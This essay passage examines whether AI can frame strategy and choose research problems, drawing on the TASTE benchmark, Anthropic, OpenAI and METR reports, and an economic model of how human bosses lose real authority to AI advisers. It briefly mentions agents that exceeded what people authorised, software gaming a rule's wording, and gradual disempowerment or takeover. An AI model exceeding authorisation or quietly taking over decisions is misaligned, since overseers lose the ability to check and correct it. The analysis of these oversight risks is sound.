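Some 2026 results contradict the claim that language models cannot produce anything new. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that these models have found new mathematical constructions and helped to solve open scientific problems. It also offers an explanation of how training on known facts can lead to unknown ones.

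It builds on a method statisticians use to estimate how much they have not seen. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that the next bird will be a species new to her is about 20 in 100. In general, if *n*₁ of *N* observations are of things seen exactly once, the probability that the next observation is of something new is about *n*₁/*N*, so many one-off sightings suggest that there is a lot left to find.

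The paper applies this idea to facts that appear only once in a model's training data, and its theory predicts that these facts drive the model's ability to make discoveries. The researchers tested this in materials science and in the study of how genes switch on and off, by training models on data with different proportions of one-off facts. They counted a discovery only when a model exactly reproduced a result that became known after its training data ended. They report that the experiments support the theory.

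These results were new to the models, which is enough to show that a system trained on the past can produce true statements missing from its training data. But the researchers had decided what kind of result to look for, so a model that predicted a new material was answering somebody else's question. Felin could more easily defend the narrower claim that models have difficulty coming up with new questions.

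### Averages and exceptions

Felin's second argument is that AI learns from populations, while strategy is about one company. Suppose nine out of ten bakeries sell more after they start serving coffee. A baker whose sister runs the café next door has good reason to think hers is the exception. Felin worries that a system trained on many bakeries will recommend that she serve coffee anyway.

The baker can tell a language model about her sister, and the model can take this into account. This is harder if her reason is a theory that nobody else holds. For example, she may believe that people in her town would pay to bake their own bread in her ovens, but there are no records of bakeries that tried it.

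Felin adds that companies make unusual profits where people disagree, because a business that everyone can see is promising will attract competitors. According to Felin, a 2025 paper by Luca Gius on startup competitions found that disagreement among the judges best predicted a startup's success. Suppose four judges score one startup 6, 6, 6 and 6 out of 10, and another 10, 9, 3 and 2. Both average 6, so a system that ranks them by average score treats them as equals, although Gius's result would favour the second.

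However, software can calculate the spread of the judges' scores. If disagreement predicts success across many startups, a machine can learn that pattern like any other. The machine would still need judges who see things differently. In the venture tournament, most of the GPT-5 models ranked the projects similarly, so people may be valuable as a source of real disagreement even if software makes the final choice.

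His other evidence is Maxime Bonelli's 2025 study of venture capitalists, who invest in young companies. As Felin reports it, those who adopted machine learning and similar tools invested more in startups that resembled past successes. They became better at predicting ordinary outcomes but less likely to back the unusual companies that turned into rare, enormous successes. Missing those companies is expensive because a fund that puts equal amounts into 20 startups can lose everything on 19 and still get five times its money back if the last one returns 100 times what it cost.

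Bonelli's finding is good evidence that tools trained on past successes can steer investors towards the familiar. It is weaker evidence about what AI could do. Investors who wanted safer bets may have been keener to adopt the tools, which Felin does not discuss. The investors could also have asked their software to look for companies unlike any in the records. In the venture tournament, the best models spotted the biggest successes about as well as the managers did. The models' forecasts also count against Felin's statement that a language model can say "nothing useful about the future".

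### Why would a banker think of groceries?

Felin's third argument is against Lakhani's view that most innovation is recombination. Felin objects that recombination does not explain why anyone would pick one pair of ideas, such as brokerages and grocery chains, over all the others. Charles Merrill noticed that pair because he had a theory about why a chain store made money. He also used the theory to decide which features of the chain store to copy, and he chose the branches and the low prices.

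In Felin's view, language models combine things based on what has gone together in the past, so they cannot treat something as relevant if nobody has done so before. A strategist can use a theory to do this, and even to come up with ingredients that did not exist before.

*Can AI Do Strategy?*, by Csaszar and colleagues, summarises a study by Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam that compared people with eight language models at finding analogies for business problems. People often overlooked good analogies but rarely used bad ones. The models rarely missed good analogies but often suggested bad ones that sounded coherent. This suggests that the models have some sense of what is relevant to a problem but are not selective enough. Felin is right that somebody then has to choose among the suggestions, but this is no reason to think that only people could ever do so.

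Lakhani and Hullman even draw different lessons from the same experiment, which Lakhani and colleagues published in 2024. Lakhani cites it to show that people working with AI produce more valuable and workable ideas than a crowd of people alone. Hullman cites it, along with several other studies, to show that language models' ideas are less novel than people's. Both can be right, because an idea can be useful without being very original. Such ideas may be enough for a company that wants a better delivery schedule, but a company whose whole industry is dying may need more original ones.

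Hullman also points out that language models are good at finding a small detail in a long document but can be surprisingly bad at noticing that something is missing. This weakness matters for framing, as when the housing officer noticed that the city's table left out low-rent homes and added them.

### Four levels of strategy

Csaszar and colleagues describe four levels of strategy that differ in how much reasoning about causes they need. The levels form a "causal ladder", adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the framing left to people gets harder at higher levels.

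| Level | Question | Example | Framing left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prediction | What will happen if this continues? | Hiring staff to match a sales forecast | Choosing which outcomes and forecasts matter |
| 2. Intervention | What happens if we do this? | Spending more on marketing | Setting the objective and the actions to compare |
| 3. Extrapolation | What would happen if we did something new to us? | Apple designing its own laptop chips after doing so for phones | Deciding which analogies apply, and how far |
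| 4. New models | What would make this future possible? | Steve Jobs and the Macintosh | Defining a new problem |

Deciding how to intervene raises a different question from predicting what will happen. A food delivery company such as DoorDash may notice that customers who receive discount coupons are more likely to order, which is enough for a forecast. But if many of them would have ordered anyway, sending coupons to everybody wastes money, so the company has to find out which customers order because of the coupon.

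Csaszar and colleagues put framing problems at the top of the ladder and call it "a distinctly human activity", though they leave open whether it will remain so. They also do not know whether AI must learn to reason about causes to do well at the upper levels, or whether prediction, search and trial and error will be enough.

Csaszar replies to Felin that AI need not think as people do, just as aeroplanes do not flap their wings. The history of speech recognition supports him. Fred Jelinek, who ran IBM's speech recognition laboratory, reportedly joked that his system improved every time he fired a linguist. But a new kind of business is harder to score than a transcript. Neither Felin's theories nor Csaszar's searches provide a score before the business is tried, and a person's confidence in her theory cannot replace that score.

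A language model does not necessarily help people frame problems either. Csaszar and colleagues describe an experiment by Kanis and co-authors on how people understand a strategic problem under time pressure. With a language model, people considered more aspects of the problem but understood them in less depth, and their foresight did not improve. They may also have felt less ownership of the analysis.

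### Goals that change during the work

Hullman's main argument would hold even if AI became very good at framing. She describes strategy as a process in which a company keeps asking questions, collecting information and revising what it wants. This means people cannot simply state their goals at the start and come back for the result. Her description is close to Dewey's idea of an end-in-view.

Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to reduce waiting times in its emergency department. The agent proposes sending some patients home sooner. A nurse who reads the draft objects that many of these patients live alone, and the hospital decides that nobody should go home at night without someone to look after them. Nobody had thought of this requirement until they saw the plan. If the staff had seen only a finished schedule with shorter waits, they might have missed its assumption that patients would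 have someone to look after them at home.

Hullman thinks people have to understand the assumptions that an AI system makes at each step. Otherwise, she argues, they have no reason to expect its strategies to serve their goals. A well-designed agent could make this easier by stopping to ask about patients who live alone, but the staff would still have to answer.

Her argument shows why people should check and correct frames, but not that they must invent them. Even if the agent suggested every frame the hospital considers, the nurse's objection would still matter. Her argument also assumes that strategy exists to serve human goals. Few people would dispute that premise, but it doesn't limit what AI can do.

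### Professional judgement

Sako compares strategists with doctors, lawyers and auditors, whose work sociologists divide into diagnosis, inference and treatment. A strategist advising on buying another company collects the financial facts (diagnosis), interprets them using her knowledge of finance (inference), and recommends a deal (treatment). Sako expects AI to automate much of the diagnosis and some of the inference. Treatment is harder to automate because it depends on judging a particular situation and on know-how that experts struggle to put into words.

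Somebody has to decide what the problem is before the search for a solution can begin. Sako points out that exams give people the problems, so passing one shows less about professional judgement than it seems to. She makes the same complaint about Csaszar's framework, in which AI can search faster and use richer representations but the problem is left unspecified. She accepts that AI could suggest problems as well as solutions, but expects people to choose among them, and different companies to choose differently.

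Her point about exams is strong, and it applies to the experiments on business plans and startups, where people always stated the problem. Her point about know-how is weaker. Most people cannot explain how they recognise a face, yet machines have learned to do it from examples. Know-how may be hard to automate mainly where examples are few, or where nobody can quickly tell whether a decision was good. Sako herself says that many strategic tasks are hard for AI because no simple rule connects an action with its result, and she accepts that technology may one day make such tasks easier to learn.

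Sako also asks whether people would want AI to do strategy if it could. Aaron Chatterji of Duke University, who was also OpenAI's chief economist when the debate was published, similarly distinguishes what AI can do from what people will let it do. He expects people to stay involved in many cases because they want a person to answer for the result. Sako doubts that many people would find it morally repugnant to let AI do most strategic work, though they might feel that way about jobs that depend on human contact. But she thinks scholars should still debate whether such a future is desirable, even if AI turns out to be good at strategy.

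## How well do AI systems choose which research problems to pursue?

In late 2026, AI systems are much better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research, though few studies have tested the choice directly. Most of the evidence is open to Sako's complaint about exams, that somebody has already set the questions. Much of the evidence also comes from AI companies, which use their own models to build new ones and publish figures on that work. The companies decide what to measure and release, and outsiders can check few of the figures.

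In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report from June 2026, the company describes how its staff take on harder work as they gain experience. The progression has three steps:

1. Carry out a task that somebody else has specified, such as repairing a broken export button.
2. Design the approach to a given goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load.
3. Choose the problem, such as deciding what the team should build next quarter.

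The steps overlap, because research taste also matters at step two. For example, an engineer investigating a slow network has to decide whether to start with the cables or the software, and a good guess can save days. But the question of whether the network deserves attention comes up only at step three.

### Carrying out a task

Anthropic gives every new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

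The company warns that these numbers depend on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so they don't imply that a real model could be trained 52 times faster. The comparison between the two models is more informative, because both started from the same code. The task also tests only step one, since Anthropic had decided beforehand that faster was better and the model could measure its progress by timing the code.

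Claude also writes most of Anthropic's code. The company put the share at over 80% in May 2026 and at over 90% in a September stock-market filing, which Rai describes in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. These figures don't show who decided that the company needed the code.

### Designing the approach to a given goal

Anthropic's most impressive example at step two is a project on weak supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so researchers study a smaller version of the problem, in which a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. The weak model's own performance is the floor. The ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Researchers then measure how much of the gap a method closes:

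share of gap closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Anthropic reported that two human researchers took about a week to close about 23% of the gap between a weak model's performance and the ceiling, and that a group of Claude agents closed 97%. If the weak model got 60% of questions right and the ceiling were 80%, the humans' method would reach 64.6% and the agents' 79.4%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other.

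The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. Two people work about 80 hours in a normal week, so the agents had roughly ten times as long. The result shows what a modest budget can now buy, but the extra time makes it weaker evidence that the agents had better ideas.

People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The researchers wanted a way to supervise powerful AI, and the score was a stand-in for that goal. The agents came close to the maximum score without fully achieving the goal. Somebody then has to make the step-three decision of whether to improve the method, change the score or drop the problem.

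An independent study had a less encouraging result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both case studies. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail, but the agents had no ready-made score to aim for and had to satisfy people who knew the question well.

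### Old questions in mathematics

In mathematics, solving a problem is unusually easy to separate from choosing one, because whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on who posed the problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has a set of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He left hundreds of unsolved problems when he died in 1996, and had offered cash prizes for some, with larger sums for those he thought harder. An AI system that solves one has done something no person had managed, but Erdős had already decided that the question was worth asking.

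In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. One result concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and another proves a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Mathematicians have worked on both topics for generations, so the model did not have to discover that they were important.

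The rest of the manuscripts would be evidence of taste only if the model picked its own topics and mathematicians found the answers worth having. Lean can't test the second condition, because it only checks whether proofs are correct. A program could prove any number of true statements that wouldn't deserve a paper, such as that 48,611 times 3 is 145,833.

### Choosing the next step in an investigation

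Most research decisions are smaller than the choice of a problem. In the June report, Anthropic tested Claude models on some of these smaller decisions, using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on questions such as why a training run kept crashing. The company picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

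Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

This doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when they had chosen badly. As a check, the company ran the test on another 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. There, the models won only about 20% of the time. Suppose that 20% is also Mythos Preview's own figure, and let *q* be the share of all moments when researchers choose badly. The model would win more than half of all comparisons only if

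0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*) > 0.5

which requires *q* to be above 0.68. Anthropic's researchers would have to be going astray more than two-thirds of the time.

Another problem is that the judge may have been biased towards the model's idea. It had information that the researcher's idea had led to a detour, but nobody had tried the model's, and an untried idea can easily look better than one that failed. A Claude judge may also favour suggestions that resemble its own.

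The improvement between models is better evidence than either percentage, because the same kind of judge scored both models on the same moments. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so the true improvement could be much smaller than 13 points, or larger. The test still belongs to step two, because a researcher had already decided what to investigate.

### Choosing between research proposals

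*TASTE*, published by Baig, Joren and Benton in August 2026, is the closest thing to a test of step three. Two of them work at Anthropic, and the third took part in its research fellowship. The benchmark tests whether AI models prefer the same proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers do. Nobody carried out the projects, so these preferences can't be checked against results.

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that professional researchers had written for four-month projects. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write a question that could have prompted each one, added some questions of their own, and had the model write 135 new proposals in answer to 45 of them. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers worked on each question, scoring alone and then revising their scores after discussing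 their disagreements in pairs.

Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched a colleague's only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about after discussion. For the final benchmark, they also required a gap of at least two points between the proposals' scores, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Other researchers agreed with the preferred answer in an estimated 77% of these pairs.

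Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models tested, at 60%. The lowest score was about 41%, and guessing would give 50%. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. If all 19 models had guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would typically have scored about 60%, so Fable 5's score alone is little evidence of taste. But the score may reflect more than luck, because it rose from 48% to 60% when Fable 5 reasoned for longer. Fable 5 improved by the same amount in a harder version of the test, where it saw one proposal at a time, and it was the only model that improved in both.

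Some of the errors suggest that the models tend to accept the problem they are given when they should be asking whether it is worth solving. Baig and colleagues told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, since a proposal can answer a poor question well. The models often ignored this instruction. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied on that question, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different ones. Hiding the question improved the models' scores on same-question pairs by 17 points. This evidence is tentative because there were only 18 such pairs.

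The researchers' own disagreements show what taste consists of. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the causes.

| Cause of disagreement | Share | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work | 32% | Better reading and memory |
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will work | 23% | Running the experiment |
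| Different views of a proposal's importance, feasibility and novelty, or of how to combine them | 21% | Partly evidence, partly judgement |
| Doubt over how far a proposal answers its question | 5% | A clearer task |
| Other causes | 19% | Varies |

AI could already help a good deal with the first row. The second row requires prediction, and the venture tournament found that models can beat people at that. The third row includes some factual questions, such as whether anyone has tried the idea before, but somebody has to decide how to weigh importance against feasibility.

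### Who sets the priorities at OpenAI and Anthropic

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on how much of their research AI does. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In Anthropic's terms, this is mostly step one, with some of step two.

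OpenAI adds that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system. People also intervened at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produce by type of work and found that very little of it was high-level planning. This fits OpenAI's claim about priorities, but the amount of text is a poor measure of influence. For example, if an agent writes 10,000 lines of code for an experiment and then one sentence that persuades the team to abandon the project, the sentence has more influence than the code.

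Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale of automation levels from Epoch AI. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at the "collaborates" level, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At the next level, "leads", AI can do most of the task from start to finish after a high-level instruction, while a person supervises. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above.

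Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records from July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. The company used its own product, Claude, to investigate how each kind of task was done and a separate Claude to rate the level of automation, so the index is the company's estimate of its own work.

A task at the "leads" level still starts with a person's instruction, so the 26% estimate, even if accurate, is not the share of research topics that Claude chose. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system has to identify the problem itself only at the highest level, where it must also plan the work, test the solution and put it into use without human involvement. Anthropic has found no work at that level.

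This definition could hide a change in who chooses the problems. Suppose Claude started proposing every project and a manager approved each one before release. A person would still be involved, so the work would not reach the highest level, even though Claude would be doing most of step three. The company could detect this only by recording where each project idea came from.

### What METR found in November 2026

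METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, made a newer assessment after Anthropic let it examine internal data and interview staff for 11 weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, though it thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

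The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's staff mainly used the models as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized one of METR's conclusions: AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

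METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on this question, but readers have to take much of it on trust. METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Infobae notes that METR also warned that its measure of progress relies on tasks that are easy to verify. A company could therefore double its pace on that measure while its models got better at choosing problems only slowly or not at all.

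### Could a test recognise better taste than the experts'?

| Evidence | Step tested | Who chose the problem | Who or what judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code | 1 | Anthropic | A clock and fixed checks |
| Weak supervision | 2 | Anthropic's researchers | A score they had designed |
| Kirgis and colleagues | 2 | The original authors | The same authors |
| The 129 moments | 2 | Anthropic's researchers | Claude |
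| TASTE | Part of 3 | People and Claude, through the questions behind the proposals | Safety researchers |

Only TASTE reaches step three, and even there the models compared finished proposals rather than coming up with their own. It also scores models on how often they agree with experts, which limits what it can detect. Suppose one proposal in every pair is better, and the experts pick it 80% of the time. An AI system with perfect taste would then score only 80%, because it would be marked wrong whenever the experts were mistaken, while a system that copied the experts, mistakes included, would score 100%.

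A low score is easier to interpret than a high one. If the preferred answers are mostly right, a model that agrees with them only half the time can't have very good taste. But if models improve enough to score above the researchers' 77%, that could mean either that their judgement matches the researchers' or that they have learned the researchers' habits. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of earlier ratings, some models looked for the techniques that particular researchers liked.

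The benchmark also leaves out many of the decisions where taste matters most. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which a confident researcher saw a large difference, because otherwise there was too little agreement to measure anything. That was reasonable, but great scientists often become known for pursuing a problem that their colleagues thought was hopeless or dull, and they would have scored poorly at the time on a test based on agreement.

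Other researchers avoid this limit by measuring taste against later outcomes. Baig and colleagues list some of these measures, including citations, conference acceptance, and whether an idea works when tested. An AI system could predict these outcomes better than any expert. But citations partly reflect fashion and the size of a field, so a model trained to predict them might learn to recommend whatever is already popular. Experimental results are a better guide to which ideas work, but they don't show which problems were worth pursuing.

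Suppose a research fund can afford only one of two equally expensive projects. The first has an 80% chance of reducing how much chatbots flatter their users. The second has a 10% chance of producing a reliable way to detect AI systems that hide their goals. The fund should pick the second only if its success would be worth more than eight times as much as the first's. An AI system could estimate both probabilities, but deciding whether the second success is worth that much requires a value judgement.

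AI can still become useful at step three because most research problems, like most everyday goals, are means to something else. For example, an AI system could get very good at choosing the projects most likely to produce a more accurate model without deciding whether a more accurate model is worth having.

### Is taste one more skill that AI will learn?

Anthropic suggests that AI systems may lack research taste for a time and then acquire it. It compares taste with explaining why a joke is funny, which earlier models did badly and later ones learned to do. The improvement from 51% to 64% on the research moments fits this view, and so does Fable 5's better performance on TASTE when it reasons for longer. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with researchers. They point out that Fable 5 already scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

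Anthropic also admits that it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce this ability, and that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement that distinguishes a great researcher from a competent one. One reason for doubt is that training needs a score, and research directions can take years to show results. Expert opinion is available sooner, but because experts agree 53% of the time, a model can learn very little from it.

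The TASTE results are some evidence that research taste doesn't come automatically with general ability. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models at carrying out long tasks, yet both scored close to chance. But the margins of error are wide, so their true ability may be higher than their scores, and no company is known to have trained a model specifically for the test.

AI could speed up research a great deal even if people keep choosing the directions. Anthropic points out that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that big new ideas are years apart. If AI does most of this other work, each researcher can steer far more projects, although human review may then become the bottleneck.

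An AI system may not need good taste in problems when experiments are cheap. Suppose an expert picks projects that succeed one time in five, and an AI system's picks succeed one time in 50. If the system can run ten projects for the price of one of the expert's, both average 0.2 successes for the same money. This works only if successes are cheap to recognise, as with faster code. It fails for results like the weak-supervision method, which scored well in the experiment but did not transfer cleanly to larger models.

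Repeating a larger version of TASTE with each new generation of models would help distinguish the two views. If taste is one more skill, scores should rise over the next few years much as they did for coding. If models keep improving at steps one and two but still do little better than chance at choosing between proposals, that would suggest current training lacks something taste requires.

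## How could people lose the choice of goals without anyone taking it from them?

An AI system can gain influence over goals even without good taste in problems. People can hand it one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason, until they are approving goals they no longer really choose. The people in charge can keep their titles while this happens.

### How organisations hand over decisions

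Csaszar and colleagues describe a "delegation ladder" alongside their causal ladder. It ranks how much an organisation lets AI decide. They compare its four tiers to the career of a human strategist. The last column of the table applies the tiers to an imaginary city bus service.

| Tier | Human equivalent | What the AI does | In the bus service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Informational support | Analyst | Gathers and summarises information | Summarises ticket sales and complaints |
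| 2. Tactical recommender | Associate | Proposes options within a frame that people set | Drafts three timetables for the director |
| 3. Bounded operator | Unit manager | Makes recurring decisions within limits | Reroutes buses every day on a fixed budget |
| 4. Strategic executive | Chief executive | Proposes or makes major commitments | Replaces all evening buses with shared taxis |

AI already works as an analyst in many companies. How much further it rises depends on four conditions:

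- People can score its decisions credibly and repeatedly.
- They can limit the damage from a mistake, or undo it.
- They can state what a good result is.
- They can audit the system and hold somebody responsible for it.

Rerouting buses meets these conditions fairly well. The director can see by the evening how long passengers waited, and she can bring back the old route the next morning. Scrapping evening buses is harder to undo and to judge, because people may sell their cars or move house depending on what the city does, and the effects take years to appear.

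None of the conditions is about how the system reasons. Csaszar and colleagues argue that organisations always insist on performance but can sometimes do without an explanation. A system could therefore become a chief executive without understanding causes, and one that reasons very well might remain an analyst because nobody can check its work. So they expect AI to enter strategy first where its performance is easiest to measure.

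Csaszar and colleagues compare the use of AI in strategy with algorithmic trading, in which software decides what to buy and sell. Once firms could reliably measure that the software did better than people, competition quickly pushed them to let it decide. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that strategy is harder to score than trading, so the comparison applies better to hourly pricing than to a decision about entering a new industry.

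Trading also differs from running buses because a trading firm wants profit and is scored on profit, so handing over the trades does not change the goal very much. A city wants more from its buses than any score is likely to cover.

### What happens to goals without a score

Suppose the director lets software reroute the buses and scores it by the number of passengers carried on a fixed budget. An evening bus to a housing estate on the edge of the city carries four people. The same bus would attract 15 extra passengers in the centre, so the software moves it there and gains 11. One of the four used the bus to visit her husband in hospital, but she adds only one to the score, like any other passenger. Nobody at the bus service decided that her visits mattered less than a shorter wait in the centre.

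The director can add a rule that every estate must have an evening bus. If the rule defines evening as any time after 6:00, the software may run the last bus at 6:05. Csaszar and colleagues mention this kind of problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Human managers chase passenger numbers too, and measuring a goal can also protect it. If the city had counted how many residents could reach the hospital by bus, the director would have found out about the estate sooner. But delegating to AI adds pressure by making the scored parts of the work cheaper and visibly better, while the parts without a score seem to stand still. A council that funds whatever is improving will then give a growing share of its money to goals it can measure. This risk is plausible, though nobody seems to have measured how often it happens.

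Csaszar and colleagues similarly warn that if they and other strategy scholars do not define good strategy precisely enough to test, other disciplines will build "thinner conceptions of strategy" into the tools managers use. Better measures of good strategy would help prevent this, but they would also meet one of the conditions for handing more decisions to AI.

### How a boss can lose control while keeping the right to decide

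Control can move to AI even in an organisation that never gives it the right to decide anything. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how, using an economic model that distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and they often approve whatever their divisions propose.

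In the model, a boss and an adviser consider several possible projects that look alike at first. Some would turn out so badly that neither of them should choose at random. The boss finds out what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the adviser does so with probability *e*. If the boss knows, she picks the project she prefers. If only the adviser knows, she approves his proposal, because she expects to gain something from it and might do worse by choosing herself. If neither knows, nothing happens. The adviser's choice therefore prevails with probability

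(1 − *E*) × *e*

Suppose the bus director understands 60% of decisions well enough to make them herself, and her planning software has a useful proposal half the time. If she follows its proposals only on decisions she doesn't understand, she follows the software in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of decisions. The city then buys better software and gives her several more services to run. She now understands only 10% of decisions, and the software has a proposal 95% of the time. She still signs every decision and can refuse to, but she follows the software in 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of them.

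Whether she is better off depends on how often the software's choice suits her. Call this chance α, and let her gain be 1 when she gets the option she prefers and 0 otherwise. Leaving out the effort of checking, her expected gain is

*E* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × α

| | Software's choice prevails | Her gain if α = 0.9 | Her gain if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 20% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| After the change | 85.5% | 0.87 | 0.53 |

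If the software usually suits her (α above about 0.76), she gains from the change even though she has lost control of most decisions. The main reason is that fewer opportunities go to waste. The share of cases in which neither she nor the software knows what to do falls from 20% to 4.5%.

But she may not know the value of α. To find out whether a proposal suits her, she has to understand the decision, and she now understands only one in ten. Because she relies more on the software, she would lose 0.34 if α fell from 0.9 to 0.5 without her noticing, about four times the 0.08 she would have lost before.

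A director can end up in this position without being lazy or gullible. In the model, the value of checking is 1 − α*e*, which is what she gets by knowing the answer minus what she could expect from trusting the software. With α at 0.9, better software alone cuts this value from 0.55 to 0.145. If the effort of each further check rises in proportion to how much she already checks, a director who used to understand 60% of decisions would choose to understand only about 16%, even before the city gave her any extra work.

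Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency also move control to the adviser, because both leave the boss less time to investigate. Better measurement of results does the same, because the boss can reward the adviser for good results and watch him less closely. They mention that in the 1980s General Electric's head office paid little attention to the managers of its mature businesses, relying on budgets and bonuses, but stayed closely involved in aerospace and medical equipment, where such incentives were harder to design. Csaszar's delegation ladder similarly predicts that AI will gain control first where people can score the results.

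The model's account of effort fits AI less well. A human adviser works harder when he expects his boss to overrule him less often, so she can gain by stepping back. There is little reason to think that planning software does less work after a veto, so a boss who relies on it has one less reason to give up control.

Formal authority also has some value for a boss who knows very little. If some options would harm her, she can reject any proposal until the adviser proves that it wouldn't. The bus director could reject every timetable until the software shows that each estate keeps a bus to the hospital. This works only if she thinks to ask and can check the evidence.

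Outsiders can't easily tell how much control a boss still has. Counting her vetoes is unreliable because, as Aghion and Tirole point out, an adviser may not bother to propose what he expects her to reject. If a boss vetoes almost nothing that her software proposes, either she has stopped checking or the software has learned what she wants.

The model also takes the boss's wishes as given. A director who approves nearly every proposal may still get exactly the bus service she wants, in which case she has lost control of the means but not the goal. She starts to lose control of the goal when proposals contain trade-offs she has never considered, such as between hospital visits and shorter waits, or when the advice changes what she wants.

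### When people cannot review fast enough

Overload can build up quickly, judging by Anthropic's own figures. The company reported in June 2026 that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to its shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But an engineer reviewing eight times as much code in the same hours can give each line only an eighth of the attention.

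Anthropic expects its staff to stop writing code once Claude's code is as good as theirs. If they cannot review the code as fast as Claude writes it, human review will then limit how fast the company can develop AI. The company says code review has already become a bottleneck, and its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than they can pursue.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, is that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. Suppose writing a program takes 80% of the time and reviewing it takes 20%. If AI makes the writing ten times faster, the whole job takes 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28 of the original time, so it is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the writing took no time at all, the job would be only five times faster. Any company that wants more speed than that has to shorten the review or automate it.

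Anthropic has begun to automate code review. A Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes before they enter the shared code, and the company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. This makes the code safer if engineers continue to read it as carefully as before. If they read less because Claude has already checked it, real authority moves to Claude. One employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, they realise they have "no idea" what they've been up to anymore.

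Checking a program for bugs also doesn't show whether the program should exist or why an agent wrote it. AI agents given only a goal choose their own intermediate goals, and in 2026 some went beyond what people had authorised. A reviewer who sees only the finished work may not find out which intermediate goals the agent pursued.

Some human checks cannot go any faster. Anthropic notes that more intelligence cannot make an election happen before the date a constitution sets. Voters still get their turn to choose, but if AI lets a government make ten times as many decisions between elections, they have to judge ten times as many decisions with each vote.

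### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues make a related argument about whole societies in *Position* (2025), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They think that even steady progress in AI could permanently deprive people of influence over the economy, culture and the state. They call this danger "gradual disempowerment" and contrast it with the sudden AI takeover that many researchers fear.

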